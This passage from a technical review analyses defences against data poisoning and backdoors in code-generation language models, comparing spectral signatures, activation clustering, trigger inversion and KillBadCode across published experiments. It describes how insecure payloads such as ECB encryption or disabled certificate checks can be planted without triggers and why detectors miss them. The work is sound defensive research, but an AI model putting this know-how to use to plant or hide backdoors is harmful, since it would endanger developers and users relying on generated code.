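The clustering favors even splits over splits that isolate a few points. In a CIFAR-10 class with 500 poisoned images, it will separate the poisoned images rather than divide the class into two natural halves only if the poisoned images are more than 1.7 times as far from the clean ones as the halves are from each other. The factor rises to about 5 when all 50,500 images are pooled, and to about 32 for 20 poisoned files among 80,020. So in a pooled code corpus, the two clusters are more likely to be something like web code and scientific code than poisoned and clean code.

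However, most of the increase from 8.1σ to 155σ has little to do with labels. If the 80,000 clean files were split into ten equal classes and all 20 poisoned files were in one of them, the guaranteed gap would still be 49σ. In general, C equal classes reduce the gap by a factor of about √C, which is roughly three for ten classes. For a gap of 8.1σ, the defender would need a group that contained all 20 poisoned files and only 200 clean ones.

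Labels matter less at high poisoning rates. Yan and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 5% of the data for most of the models they attacked. At 5%, the guaranteed gap for the whole corpus is 11σ, the same as for an image class that is 5% poison, although the corpus would still be more varied than the image class.

The argument is strongest for corpora that contain very little poisoned data, because the defender then badly needs something to narrow the search. The obvious candidates are the output sequence, the next token and the security of the code.

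### Trying every possible output

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, which was feasible even for a model with 1,283 labels. For a completion model, the attacker's target could be any sequence of tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257⁵, or about 3.2 × 10²³, possible five-token sequences. At a billion searches per second, trying them all would take about ten million years.

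Shen and colleagues give a similar example for LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A seven-token target could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3.4 × 10³¹.

They also tried to avoid enumeration by searching for the trigger and the target together. Their procedure adjusts a candidate trigger until the model gives similar next-token probabilities for many different prompts. It then fixes the most likely token as the first token of the target and repeats the process for the next token.

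They ran this on a backdoored LLaMA2-7B with four optimization methods, trying ten target tokens for 100 steps each. The loss jumped up and down, especially when the search moved to a new token, and the procedure did not recover the trigger and the target. In their wider tests, existing trigger-inversion methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

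These results fit the missing-class argument, but the lack of a target list is only one possible cause. Shen and colleagues say the search would be hard even for a defender who knew the target. Tokens are discrete, so a search can't adjust them gradually the way it can adjust a pixel's color. The same trigger also has to work for many prompts and produce several target tokens in the right order. Li and Yang recovered triggers made of discrete tokens when the task had classes, so discreteness alone is probably not the explanation. But they used a different method on different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

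The huge number of possible sequences matters much less for filtering training data, because a filter only has to consider sequences that occur in the corpus. If the files average 1,000 tokens, 80,020 of them contain at most about 80 million five-token sequences, which a computer can easily sort. These include any five-token payload that the attacker has written out in full. Even a scan of a finished model can avoid enumerating every possible sequence, since Shen and colleagues' final method reconstructs the target one token at a time.

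### Using the next token as a label

A simpler substitute is the next token itself. The defender could find every place in the corpus where the programmer chose ECB, record the model's representation just before that choice, and look for outliers among these representations. (This treats `MODE_ECB` as one token, although a real tokenizer may split it.)

In a favorable case, this raises ε considerably. If a corpus has 20 poisoned uses of ECB and 200 clean ones, the poison makes up 9.1% of the group, the same share as in the CIFAR-10 class with 500 poisoned images, and the guaranteed gap falls from 155σ to 8.1σ.

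The next token gives no reason to expect the poisoned examples to look different from the rest of the group. A picture of a truck doesn't match the label "deer," but `MODE_ECB` is valid Python after `AES.`, and the code before it usually fits a secure mode just as well as an insecure one.

Yan and colleagues make the same observation about a web application that turns a template into a page. The secure and insecure completions are both valid Python and suit the context, and they differ only in security.

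Grouping by next token therefore restores the shared-class assumption but not the contradiction assumption, much as in clean-label poisoning. Detection could still work, since spectral methods caught many clean-label images, but the attackers had made those images hard to classify without the trigger. In a group of ECB examples, a comparable difference between poisoned and unpoisoned files would have to come from something the model relies on in the poisoned files that is absent from the others.

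A label-consistency check has even less information to use. The defender could use a clean model to estimate how likely each token is and flag the unlikely ones. The clean GPT-2 model of Schuster and colleagues, for example, gave ECB an average probability of 7.8%, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.6. That is high enough to be somewhat suspicious, but ECB in unpoisoned code has the same loss in the same context. Correct code also contains many less predictable tokens, such as names the programmer has just made up.

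Many payloads would be harder to isolate by grouping than ECB. One that Yan and colleagues tested begins with `with`, a Python keyword that programs routinely use to open files. Nearly all the examples in that group would be clean, so grouping by the first token would hardly raise ε. Another payload is an ordinary web request except for one argument, which affects whether the program checks the server's certificate. A defender who knew to group by that argument could isolate the payload, but could also just search for it.

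A defender who doesn't know the payload has to examine every group. That is tolerable when the spectral filter has ten classes to check. With 20 poisoned examples and 50,257 possible tokens, the filter would flag up to 1.5 × 20 × 50,257, or about 1.5 million, positions. That averages about 19 positions per file in a corpus of 80,020 files. Deleting every file with a flagged position could remove most of the corpus.

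SPECTRE avoids this by removing examples only from the class with the highest average score. But among tens of thousands of groups, some will contain natural subgroups as distinct as the poison. For example, two unrelated libraries may use the same function name.

Payloads can also vary between examples, and *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Manoel and colleagues) shows that some parts of a payload never need to appear in the poisoned data.

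### Using "insecure" as a label

Grouping code by meaning would deal with some of this variation. If the defender could put all the insecure code in one group, payloads with the same weakness would end up together however the attacker had written them. But someone would first have to identify which code is insecure, which is most of what the filter was meant to do.

CodeScan, a detection tool by Yan and colleagues, examines finished models rather than training data, but it also depends on a judgment about security. The defender lists the types of vulnerability to look for and provides clean prompts for each type (20 in the experiments). Yan and colleagues compare this to ordinary security audits, which also focus on a limited number of well-known weaknesses. They say the tool is not meant to find uncommon or previously unknown weaknesses, so an attacker who chooses one outside the list may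 go unnoticed.

Judging whether code is insecure has become much easier, though. Yan and colleagues tested several language models on 300 pieces of vulnerable code, half disguised to get past static analysis tools and half to get past GPT-4. When the prompt did not name the vulnerability, GPT-4 identified it in 36% of the first half and 12% of the second, while GPT-5 mini identified it in about 95% of each. When the prompt named the vulnerability, GPT-5 mini recognized it in 100% of the first half and 98% of the second.

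This makes it harder to claim that the defender lacks the necessary judgment. But every piece of code in the test was vulnerable, so the results measure recall but not false positives. A model that called all code insecure would have scored 100%, yet it would have put an entire corpus in the "insecure" group.

Results on actual training data are also much worse. Gao and colleagues tried to find poisoned examples from eight attacks involving the web template vulnerability. CodeQL, a static analysis tool, missed between 47% and 100% of them, depending on the attack, and detection with a language model missed between 62% and 89%. Differences in the models and prompts could explain some of the gap from the 95% above. Recognizing a vulnerability in a short piece of code is probably also easier than finding it in a long file.

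Even a perfect judge of security would group honest mistakes with the poisoned code. Some defenders won't mind, because they don't want to train on insecure code whoever wrote it. They can delete the whole group without needing a representation filter. A defender who wants to separate planted code from honest mistakes still needs a gap between the two, and the label "insecure" doesn't create one because it applies equally to both.

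### Detection without any label

The main objection is that some detectors have worked without a class or a substitute for one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues filtered poisoned translation and question-answering data by looking for repeated wording in the outputs. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi studied code models that predict a function's name from its body. They pooled all the training examples and still found almost all the poisoned ones with a modified spectral method.

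Those models produce sequences, as completion models do, so the absence of a target class cannot by itself make detection fail. Detection may have worked on them because more of the data was poisoned. In the example that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi use to illustrate their method, 5% of the whole dataset was poisoned. That is roughly the share an image filter would encounter within a single class, and 200 times the share in the standard corpus of Gao and colleagues.

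## The view that detection fails because the poisoned input carries no trigger

Most attacks that detectors have caught add a marker to the input, such as an altered pixel or an invented signature. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) argues that detectors find the trace of this marker, and that they fail on code because an attacker can poison it without adding one.

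Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack behind this argument in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*. It targets models that learn to write Python code from English descriptions by training on descriptions paired with code that carries them out. The attacker leaves the description unchanged and replaces the secure code with insecure code that does the same job. For instance, if the description asks for a secure connection, the poisoned code might connect without checking the server's certificate.

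The attack works with little poisoned data. Poisoning 20 examples, or 2.9% of the training data, gave an attack success rate of 12% to 33% on CodeBERT and 33% to 41% on CodeT5+, depending on the type of weakness. Both models had been pre-trained on large collections of code. With up to 40 poisoned examples, or 5.8%, the highest success rate was 81%. The poisoning did not measurably change the quality of the code either model wrote.

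Improta calls the attack "triggerless," meaning it has no inserted marker. The kind of task the developer describes sets off the payload instead. Yan and colleagues, who also tested poisoning without a marker, treat the ordinary context as an implicit trigger. Attacks on code completion usually have to rely on this kind of trigger.

There is good reason to expect detectors to struggle when the poisoned input carries no trigger. According to Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, the intuition behind spectral signatures is that learned representations contain a trace of the inserted trigger. The attack by Cotroneo and colleagues inserts no trigger, so the model can only associate the insecure code with the subject of the description, which clean examples may share. Comparing the description with the code doesn't help either, because the code performs the described task.

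### Improta's experiment

Improta enlarged the earlier dataset to 1,610 pairs of descriptions and code. For 375 of the descriptions, the dataset has both a secure and an insecure version of the code. Improta kept 100 of the insecure versions for testing, leaving 275 that could serve as poison. Descriptions that gave away a weakness were rewritten by hand.

The training set had 1,200 examples, of which 60, 120, 180 or 240 (5% to 20%) were poisoned. Improta trained CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, which also learns from the syntactic structure of code. All three used an encoder, which turns the description into vectors, and a decoder, which generates code from them.

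The spectral test used the encoder's output as the representation. The table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order, and adds the expected scores for a random tenth of the data.

| Poisoning rate | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.14 / 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.10 |
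| 15% | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.42 / 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.10 / 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0.34 | 0.25 / 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.10 / 0.13 |

A tenth is the right comparison because the detector seems to have flagged about that much of the data. The flagged share of a dataset equals εR/P, where ε is the poisoning rate, R is recall and P is precision. This is roughly 10% in most rows, though nearer 6% for AST-T5 at 5% poison. On the clean training set, the detector's accuracy was 0.90, so it flagged a tenth of the data there too.

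At 5% poison, CodeBERT's scores exactly match those of a random pick. At 20%, the detector found about 4 of the 240 poisoned examples, while a random pick would have found 24. AST-T5 also did worse than chance at 10% and 15%, and only slightly better at 20%.

On CodeT5+, by contrast, the detector found two to three times as many poisoned examples as a random sample of the same size at every poisoning rate. Luck doesn't explain that difference, but the detector still found far too few poisoned examples to be a useful filter.

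Improta attributes the rising F1 for CodeT5+ to the growing number of poisoned examples, which should make them easier to tell apart from clean ones. The recall figures of 28%, 21%, 25% and 25% don't fit this explanation very well, because the detector caught about the same share of poisoned examples when there were four times as many. F1 rose because precision did, and precision tends to rise when there are more poisoned examples to find; even the random pick's F1 doubles.

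The detector was more likely reacting to the subject of the descriptions. All the poison came from the 275 tasks with an insecure version. If the detector flagged about a quarter of these tasks, poisoned or not, its recall would be about 25% at every poisoning rate. CodeBERT's results could be the same effect in reverse, with these tasks lying unusually close to the average. Running the detector on the model trained without poison and counting how many of the flagged examples were later poisoned could test this. Improta reports only the detector's overall performance on that model.

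### Activation clustering

Improta tried four versions of activation clustering. Improta reduced the dimensions with either principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, or t-SNE, which tries to keep similar examples close together. Improta then clustered the examples with either k-means or agglomerative clustering, which starts with each example in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups.

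The results depended heavily on these choices. On clean data, one version flagged 61% of the examples for CodeT5+ and another flagged 1%. With poison in the data, precision rarely exceeded 0.3 to 0.5. Recall sometimes reached 0.6 or 0.7 but was often lower.

With 20% of the examples poisoned, the best F1 scores for clustering were 0.34 on CodeT5+ and 0.40 on AST-T5. Scores on CodeBERT were often close to zero. At this poisoning rate, a filter that flags every example has a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.33. By this measure, clustering on CodeT5+ was hardly better than flagging every example.

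The spectral detector's best F1 was also 0.34, but half of the examples it flagged were poisoned. F1 is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector has found any signal, unless we also consider how many examples it flagged.

Semgrep, a static analysis tool that matches code against patterns of known weaknesses, did better than both methods. Its recall was about 60%, and its precision rose from 0.30 to 0.80 as the poisoning rate increased.

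A shortage of poison does not easily explain why the representation methods failed. At a poisoning rate of 20%, Tran and colleagues' lemma guarantees separability once the means of the clean and poisoned examples are 5.5σ apart, a smaller gap than it requires for an image class with 9% poison. Improta's data had no classes, which is a problem in a large corpus because the poison is diluted, but it was not diluted here. The pooled examples may still have been more varied than those in an image class.

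### Representations that leave out the code

Improta's choice of representation probably explains much of the spectral result. The encoder processes only the description, so after training it produces the same vector whether the description is paired with secure or insecure code. A poisoned example and a secure example with the same description therefore get the same outlier score, and no threshold can separate them.

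Image classifiers also compute a picture's representation without its label, but detection can still succeed because the picture contains the trigger. Improta's experiment removes the marker from the input and then searches for poison using the input alone, so it was likely to fail regardless of any trace the insecure code left elsewhere in the model.

The poison can still affect how the encoder represents descriptions, because errors in the generated code also change the encoder's parameters during training. But to separate the poisoned examples, the encoder would have to pick up some difference between their descriptions and those of clean examples about similar tasks. If the attacker hasn't changed the descriptions, the encoder might have to memorize them individually.

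The spectral test therefore supports a narrower claim than Improta's: a representation of the input is a bad place to look for poison that is only in the output. The test doesn't show whether a representation that includes the output would work better.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also used context vectors, which are weighted combinations of the encoder's outputs. The model produces one for each token it predicts, so they contain some information about what it is about to generate. But they still come from the description and the model's own prediction. To include the training example's actual code, a defender would have to run that code through the decoder and record the activations there.

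In a left-to-right completion model, the representation at a given token depends only on that token and everything before it. If two files are identical except that one sets a secure encryption mode and the other sets ECB, their representations are the same up to the point where the files diverge and can differ from there on. A defender who records the activations just before the mode will therefore miss the payload, but may capture it by recording them at the end of the file.

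Improta tested only encoder-decoder models, reasoning that the two detection methods require both an encoder and a decoder. This seems mistaken, because the methods were developed on classifiers that have no decoder and need only a vector for each example. A decoder-only model such as GPT-2 can produce one.

The objection is weaker for activation clustering, which used the last hidden layer. That layer may have processed some of the code, depending on how Improta ran the examples through the model. But the clustering results were so unstable that it is hard to conclude much from them.

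### The missing comparison with a marker

Improta did not test the detectors on a second set of poisoned data that included a trigger, so the study does not establish that the missing trigger caused the failure. If the same detectors had worked on such data, with the same models and tasks, the trigger would be the obvious explanation. Improta cites the moderate success of earlier work on code with inserted triggers, but that work also used different tasks, models and data.

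The study doesn't report the attack success rate either, and a detector may have little to find if the model has barely learned the backdoor. CodeBERT generated code poorly in these tests. Its output averaged about 10 out of 100 for similarity to the reference code, compared with 48 for CodeT5+ and 46 for AST-T5. It may have failed to separate the poison simply because it learned so little. CodeT5+ probably did learn the insecure behavior, because the attack by Cotroneo and colleagues worked well on it.

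*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for Improta's view. They studied "natural backdoors," which can arise in a model trained on clean data when an ordinary feature of the code, such as an identifier, happens to go with a particular output. In representation space, inputs with these natural triggers were deeply mixed with clean inputs and harder to distinguish from them than inputs with inserted triggers. However, the natural backdoors were also weaker, so the mixing could come from that as well as from the triggers being ordinary.

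### Finding markers without labels

If the trigger is what makes poison detectable, a defender should be able to look for the trigger directly and ignore the labels. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents KillBadCode, which does this. The method is based on the observation that ordinary code is repetitive and an inserted trigger makes it less predictable.

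Their measure of predictability comes from a 4-gram model, a simple language model that estimates the probability of a token from the three tokens before it. For a snippet s with n tokens, the average surprise is

e(s) = −(1/n) Σ log p(t_i | t_{i−3}, t_{i−2}, t_{i−1}).

The method then works as follows:

1. Train the 4-gram model on clean code in the same programming language. About 2,000 snippets are enough, and they don't need labels.
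2. Compute e(s) for each snippet in the suspect data. Delete one token at a time and compute it again. If the surprise falls, credit the drop to the deleted token.
3. Add up the drops for each token across all the snippets. Treat the ten tokens with the highest totals as likely triggers.
4. Remove every example that contains one of these tokens.

The sum in the third step matters. In one snippet, deleting the normal token `hex` reduced the surprise more than deleting the trigger did, but the trigger's total across the whole dataset was much higher. ONION, an earlier defense for ordinary text, scores each token within its own snippet. When Sun and colleagues adapted ONION to code, it wrongly flagged most of the clean examples.

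The simplicity of the 4-gram model also helps. In a test on code labeled as defective or not, KillBadCode found all the poisoned examples and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. With CodeBERT in place of the 4-gram model, recall fell to 60% and the false positive rate rose to 65%. With CodeLlama, a larger model, recall stayed at 100% but the false positive rate was 93%. Sun and colleagues suggest that large models can use the rest of the snippet to make sense of an inserted token, which a 4-gram model cannot do because it is limited to three tokens of context.

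Sun and colleagues tested five poisoning methods on each of four tasks, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The triggers were inserted name fragments, pieces of code that never run, and renamed variables. Recall was 100% in all 20 cases. They report an average false positive rate of 8.3%, although the rates for the individual cases average about 7%. The highest was 23%, for renamed variables in the defect detection data.

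At a poisoning rate of 1%, a false positive rate of 8.3% gives a precision of about 11%. The paper lists precision of 78% to 100%, which would require roughly as many poisoned examples as clean ones. The 11% figure is more relevant to a defender with a real corpus. Still, losing some clean data did little harm to the retrained models. For code repair, in which a model rewrites faulty code, removing the flagged examples cut the average attack success rate from almost 100% to 3.8%.

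These results are good evidence that a defender can find a visible marker without knowing the target label, even when there isn't one. They also depend on details that are easy to get wrong. When Sun and colleagues split the code with CodeBERT's tokenizer instead of CodeLlama's, recall on the defect detection data fell from 100% to 8%, below the false positive rate of 15%.

KillBadCode would probably struggle with Improta's attack, which adds no marker and uses code that honest programmers also write. Sun and colleagues did not test it on such an attack. They tested it on two attacks designed to make the inserted tokens look more natural, and recall stayed at about 95%. But *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) describes a better-hidden attack, and KillBadCode flagged the same tokens in the poisoned data as in clean data.

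Sun and colleagues argue that natural triggers are less effective. Their example is the token `get`, which appears in 61% of the snippets in a Python dataset. It hardly disturbs the code, but it makes a weak trigger because the model has seen it with so many different outputs.

This is convincing for a single common token, but a trigger can be ordinary without being that common. Schuster and colleagues successfully used a normal line of Python, the one that sets an encryption mode, as a trigger. Work from 2026, such as *Poison with Style*, uses ordinary coding style as the trigger.

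### Visible markers that detectors still missed

Sun and colleagues also ran spectral signatures and activation clustering on their poisoned data. All of that data contained inserted or renamed tokens, so if Improta's explanation is right, these detectors should have done fairly well. The table shows recall followed by the false positive rate, averaged over the five attacks on each task.

| Task | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | KillBadCode |
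|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 26% / 13% | 27% / 26% | 100% / 10% |
| Clone detection | 1% / 3% | 23% / 34% | 100% / 9% |
| Code search | 7% / 9% | 17% / 27% | 100% / 6% |
| Code repair | 1% / 3% | 55% / 31% | 100% / 2% |

The spectral method did better than chance only on defect detection. Clustering was clearly better than chance only on code repair, where it caught almost all the poison from two of the attacks and at most a third from the other three.

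Defect detection and clone detection, which asks whether two pieces of code do the same thing, are classification tasks. In both, the attacker gave every poisoned example the same target label. The detectors had a trigger and a target class to work with, and they still missed most of the poisoned examples. A missing trigger may make detection harder, but these failures must have another cause, because neither the trigger nor the target class was missing.

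The detectors may have failed because of how Sun and colleagues set them up. Two of their five attacks insert code that never runs, and both come from Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi. When Sun and colleagues used spectral signatures against these two attacks, they caught at most 45% of the poison on any task, and under 12% in seven of the eight cases. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi caught almost all of this kind of poison, though they used their modified method and different tasks.

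## The view that the detectors work but are badly configured

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi detected the kind of poison that Sun and colleagues missed, which suggests that poisoned code does leave a trace, but researchers have often looked for it with settings chosen for image classifiers. A defender has to decide which activations to use as the representation, how many directions to search and how many examples to remove. Poor choices can hide poison that better ones would reveal.

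Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi dropped the original loop over labels and scored all the training examples together because their models predict function names, which are sequences of words. They also changed the score and the representation.

### Searching more than one direction

Instead of the single direction v, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi use the top k directions of greatest variance. If V is the k × d matrix whose rows are the top k right singular vectors, the score of example i is

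s(x_i) = ‖(R(x_i) − R̂)Vᵀ‖₂.

The new score is the example's distance from the average, measured along only those k directions. With k = 1, it ranks the examples exactly as the original score does. The researchers chose k = 10.

They reason that inserted code is a more complicated change than an altered pixel, so its trace may be spread over several directions. Hayase and colleagues saw something similar in images. With poison at 10%, the original method removed 94% of the poisoned images when they all shared one altered pixel, but it missed most of them when the attacker altered one pixel in half of the images and a different pixel in the rest.

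A larger k often raised recall considerably, especially at low poisoning rates, but recall sometimes fell again as k grew. Each extra direction adds ordinary variation among clean examples to the score as well as any trace of the poison. Directions along which clean examples vary more also have more influence on the score. Suppose that clean examples have a standard deviation of 10 along the first direction and 2 along the tenth. A poisoned example 10 units out along the tenth is five standard deviations out, which is very unusual, but it adds 100 to the squared score, the same as a clean example one standard deviation out along the first. SPECTRE's whitening step corrects for this unequal weighting.

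### What the modified method caught

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested two kinds of target. With a static target, the model gives every triggered function the same name, "create entry." With a dynamic target, it puts the word "new" in front of the correct name, so the output differs from function to function. The trigger was a piece of code that never runs, either identical in every poisoned example or varied.

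They represented each example by either the encoder's output or its context vectors. When they used context vectors, an example's score was that of its highest-scoring vector. They then removed 1.5 times as many examples as they had poisoned and retrained the model.

The table shows results for a model that reads code as a sequence of tokens. Each cell gives recall, followed by the attack success rate after retraining.

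| Target, trigger code and poisoning rate | Java, encoder output | Java, context vectors | Python, encoder output | Python, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, identical, 1% | 99.6% / 0% | 0% / 99.9% | 100% / 0% | 56.6% / 98.7% |
| Static, identical, 5% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Static, varied, 1% | 3.9% / 97.6% | 0% / 98.0% | 99.8% / 0% | 35.7% / 93.5% |
| Static, varied, 5% | 99.9% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99.9% / 0% |
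| Dynamic, identical, 5% | 48.2% / 24.9% | 99.8% / 0% | 99.9% / 0% | 92.4% / 0.1% |
| Dynamic, identical, 10% | 97.2% / 0.4% | 98.6% / 0% | 99.9% / 0% | 99.9% / 0% |
| Dynamic, varied, 5% | 98.6% / 0% | 6.7% / 26.6% | 99.8% / 0% | 97.4% / 0% |
| Dynamic, varied, 10% | 99.0% / 0% | 93.7% / 16.0% | 99.9% / 0% | 93.2% / 0.6% |

Most of these results are excellent, but the failures are hard to predict. At 1% poison with a static target and varied trigger code, detection using the encoder output had a recall of 99.8% on Python and 3.9% on Java. With a dynamic target on Java at 5% poison, it missed half of the poison when the trigger code was identical and almost none when it varied. The pattern was reversed with the context vectors.

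The dynamic backdoors were also weaker before filtering. They worked on 28% to 70% of triggered inputs on Java and 17% to 19% on Python, compared with at least 96% for the static ones. Encouragingly, the filter found even these weakly learned backdoors.

A second model, code2seq, reads code as a set of paths through its syntax tree. On Java, spectral signatures computed from its encoder output found only 0% to 32% of the poisoned examples. Those computed from its context vectors found 93% to 98% at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, but only 65% and 34% at 1%. A defender who had tried only the encoder output would have concluded that spectral signatures don't work on this model.

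### Averaging over the whole file

The encoder output of code2seq is an unweighted average of all the path encodings, which is why Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi think it carries so little information. The context vectors are weighted averages.

They also tested averaging the context vectors themselves, using the token-sequence model on Java. With static targets at 5% poison, recall stayed at practically 100%. With dynamic targets at 10%, it fell from 98.6% to 4.8% for identical trigger code and from 93.7% to 3.8% for varied code. Removing examples at random would have found 15% of the poisoned ones.

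The two kinds of target probably differ in how much of the output they change. A static target replaces every word of the name, so all the context vectors may be unusual, which would make their average unusual too. A dynamic target adds one word to an otherwise correct name, so the average mixes an unusual vector with several ordinary ones. However, using the highest individual score does not always find more poison than scoring the average. With the decoder's states instead of context vectors, individual scoring found 24% and 53% of the poison in the two dynamic cases, compared with 29% and 38% for the average.

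Function names are only a few words long, whereas a code-completion payload may be a single token in a file of a thousand, so averaging could weaken the payload's signal much more in code completion. If a defender represents a file of L tokens by the average of their activations, and the payload changes one activation by a vector δ, the average changes by only δ/L.

Suppose a payload shifts the activation at one token by 20 units in some direction. If activations at comparable tokens in clean files have a standard deviation of 2 in that direction, the shift is 10 standard deviations. Averaged over a 1,000-token file, the shift is only 0.02 units. The averages of clean files also vary, because files differ in subject and style. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the payload moves the file's average by only 0.04 standard deviations. By comparison, the relabeled airplanes that Tran and colleagues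 detected were up to about 4 standard deviations from the birds.

This calculation assumes that the payload affects only its own token, but attention can spread the change to later ones. Averaging can then recover a signal that no single position retains, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues. In the example, suppose that each of 500 later tokens shifts by 2% of δ in the same direction. The average then moves by 11δ/1,000 instead of δ/1,000, which puts the file 0.44 standard deviations from the mean and still makes it hard to detect.

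A defender could avoid dilution by measuring at the payload itself, but that requires knowing where it is. Measuring at the last token avoids this problem, but it works only if the model still carries a trace of the payload at the end of the file. Another option is to score every token and keep the highest score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared such choices and found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in text, while the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content.

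The largest measured effect of dilution comes from a different kind of detector. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's activations to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. A classifier that averaged over tokens missed 14% of the requests in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones. One that used maximums instead missed none in the long prompts but wrongly flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. A third, which averaged over windows of ten tokens and took the highest result, missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%.

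These classifiers learned what to look for from labeled examples, whereas a spectral filter has to find the direction from unlabeled data. False alarms are also a serious problem when a filter scores every token. If an ordinary token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, 63% of clean 1,000-token files will contain at least one token that exceeds it.

### Testing 252 combinations

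*Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 settings of the spectral method against nine attacks, for 252 combinations. The settings combined seven values of k between 1 and 50, representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removal of 10% or 15% of the data. The removal shares were fixed because a real defender doesn't know the poisoning rate.

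The models wrote one-sentence summaries of Python functions. Every attack had the same fixed output, a sentence to the effect that the function loads safely from disk. The trigger was identical inserted code, varied inserted code, or identifiers renamed depending on the function. Without a defense, each attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

The researchers tested each setting by filtering the training data, retraining the model and then filtering the test inputs. They counted an attack as successful only if the triggered input passed the filter and the model then produced the attacker's sentence. A low success rate can therefore come partly from blocking inputs at test time, which would be awkward in an editor that has to respond to whatever a developer types.

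The table shows attack success with the usual setting, k = 10, followed by the lowest success under any of the 28 settings.

| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical code | 0% / 0% | 98.25% / 28.07% | 100% / 42.11% |
| Varied code | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4.29% | 100% / 99.02% |
| Renamed identifiers | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 38.95% / 13.68% |

Le and colleagues count the usual setting as suboptimal in six of the nine cases, with an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points. But attack success differs between the two settings in only five cases. The average is correct only if the sixth is a case in which both settings reduced attack success to zero.

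The drop in attack success from 100% to 4.29% is strong evidence that a bad setting can make a working method look useless. But when the attacker used varied code at 10%, none of the 28 settings brought attack success below 99%. Either that failure has another cause, or fixing it requires changing something other than k, the model and the removal share.

The filter did worst where there was most poison. More poison should make poisoned and clean examples easier to separate, but the filter also has to remove more of it. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a filter with 90% recall leaves a dataset in which slightly more than 1% of the examples are poisoned, and 1% was enough for every attack to succeed completely. If the filter removed only 10% of the data, it would have to remove nothing but poisoned examples to get all the poison.

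The best k also depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, values of 15 or more usually reduced attack success to 0%, while values below 10 mostly left it at 100%. At 5% and 10%, small values worked better. This is likely because, for the same gap between the means, the poison adds about nine times as much variance at 10% as at 1%. At high rates the poison can dominate the first few directions, so including more mostly adds noise, whereas at low rates its direction may rank much lower.

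In Gao and colleagues' corpus, where ε is 0.025%, the added variance would be 360 times smaller than at 10%. A defender might then need a k well above 50, which would also bring clean variation into the score.

CodeBERT's representations worked better against inserted code, and CodeT5's worked better against renamed identifiers. Against identical code at 10%, the best setting with CodeBERT left 42% attack success, while CodeT5 left 100%.

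Le and colleagues also examined the functions with renamed identifiers that the filter missed. With CodeBERT at 5% poison, the missed functions averaged 164 tokens and the caught ones 126, which is consistent with dilution. But with CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter, at 44 tokens compared with 59. The researchers suggest that length and complexity affect the representations enough to obscure the trigger.

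The experiments also covered Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer and larger model that, like most completion models, has only a decoder. But the task was still summarization, and choosing the optimized setting required already knowing the attack. The test therefore doesn't show that a defender could find a good setting for an unknown attack.

### Why high recall can be misleading

High recall doesn't guarantee that a filter has removed the backdoor, because the model learns from whatever poison remains. In one of the tests by Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, with code2seq on Java, the filter caught 96.0% of the poison, but the retrained model still gave the attacker's output on 31.6% of triggered inputs. In another, on Python, the filter caught only 83.8%, yet the attack's success rate fell to 0.04%. The Java dataset had 5% poison and the Python dataset 1%, so about 1,000 poisoned examples remained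 in the Java data and about 670 in the Python data.

Le and colleagues recommend negative predictive value (NPV), the share of the retained examples that are clean. If q is the share of the data that the filter removes and R is its recall,

NPV = 1 − ε(1 − R)/(1 − q).

Across all 252 combinations, the rank correlation between recall and successful defense was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for NPV. (A value of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the combinations perfectly.)

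NPV sensibly describes the data the model will be trained on, but its advantage is less useful than it appears from these figures. Much of that advantage may come from comparing datasets with different poisoning rates. At a rate of 1%, NPV can't fall below about 98.8% in these tests, however bad the filter, and attacks at that rate were also the easiest to stop. A defender has only one dataset, with an unknown poisoning rate, and for a given rate and share of data removed, NPV ranks settings in the same order as recall.

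It is therefore puzzling that the correlations reported within a single poisoning rate differ so much between recall and NPV. At 5% poison, they are −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for NPV, but only the removal share can make the two measures diverge at a fixed rate, and it has little effect on NPV.

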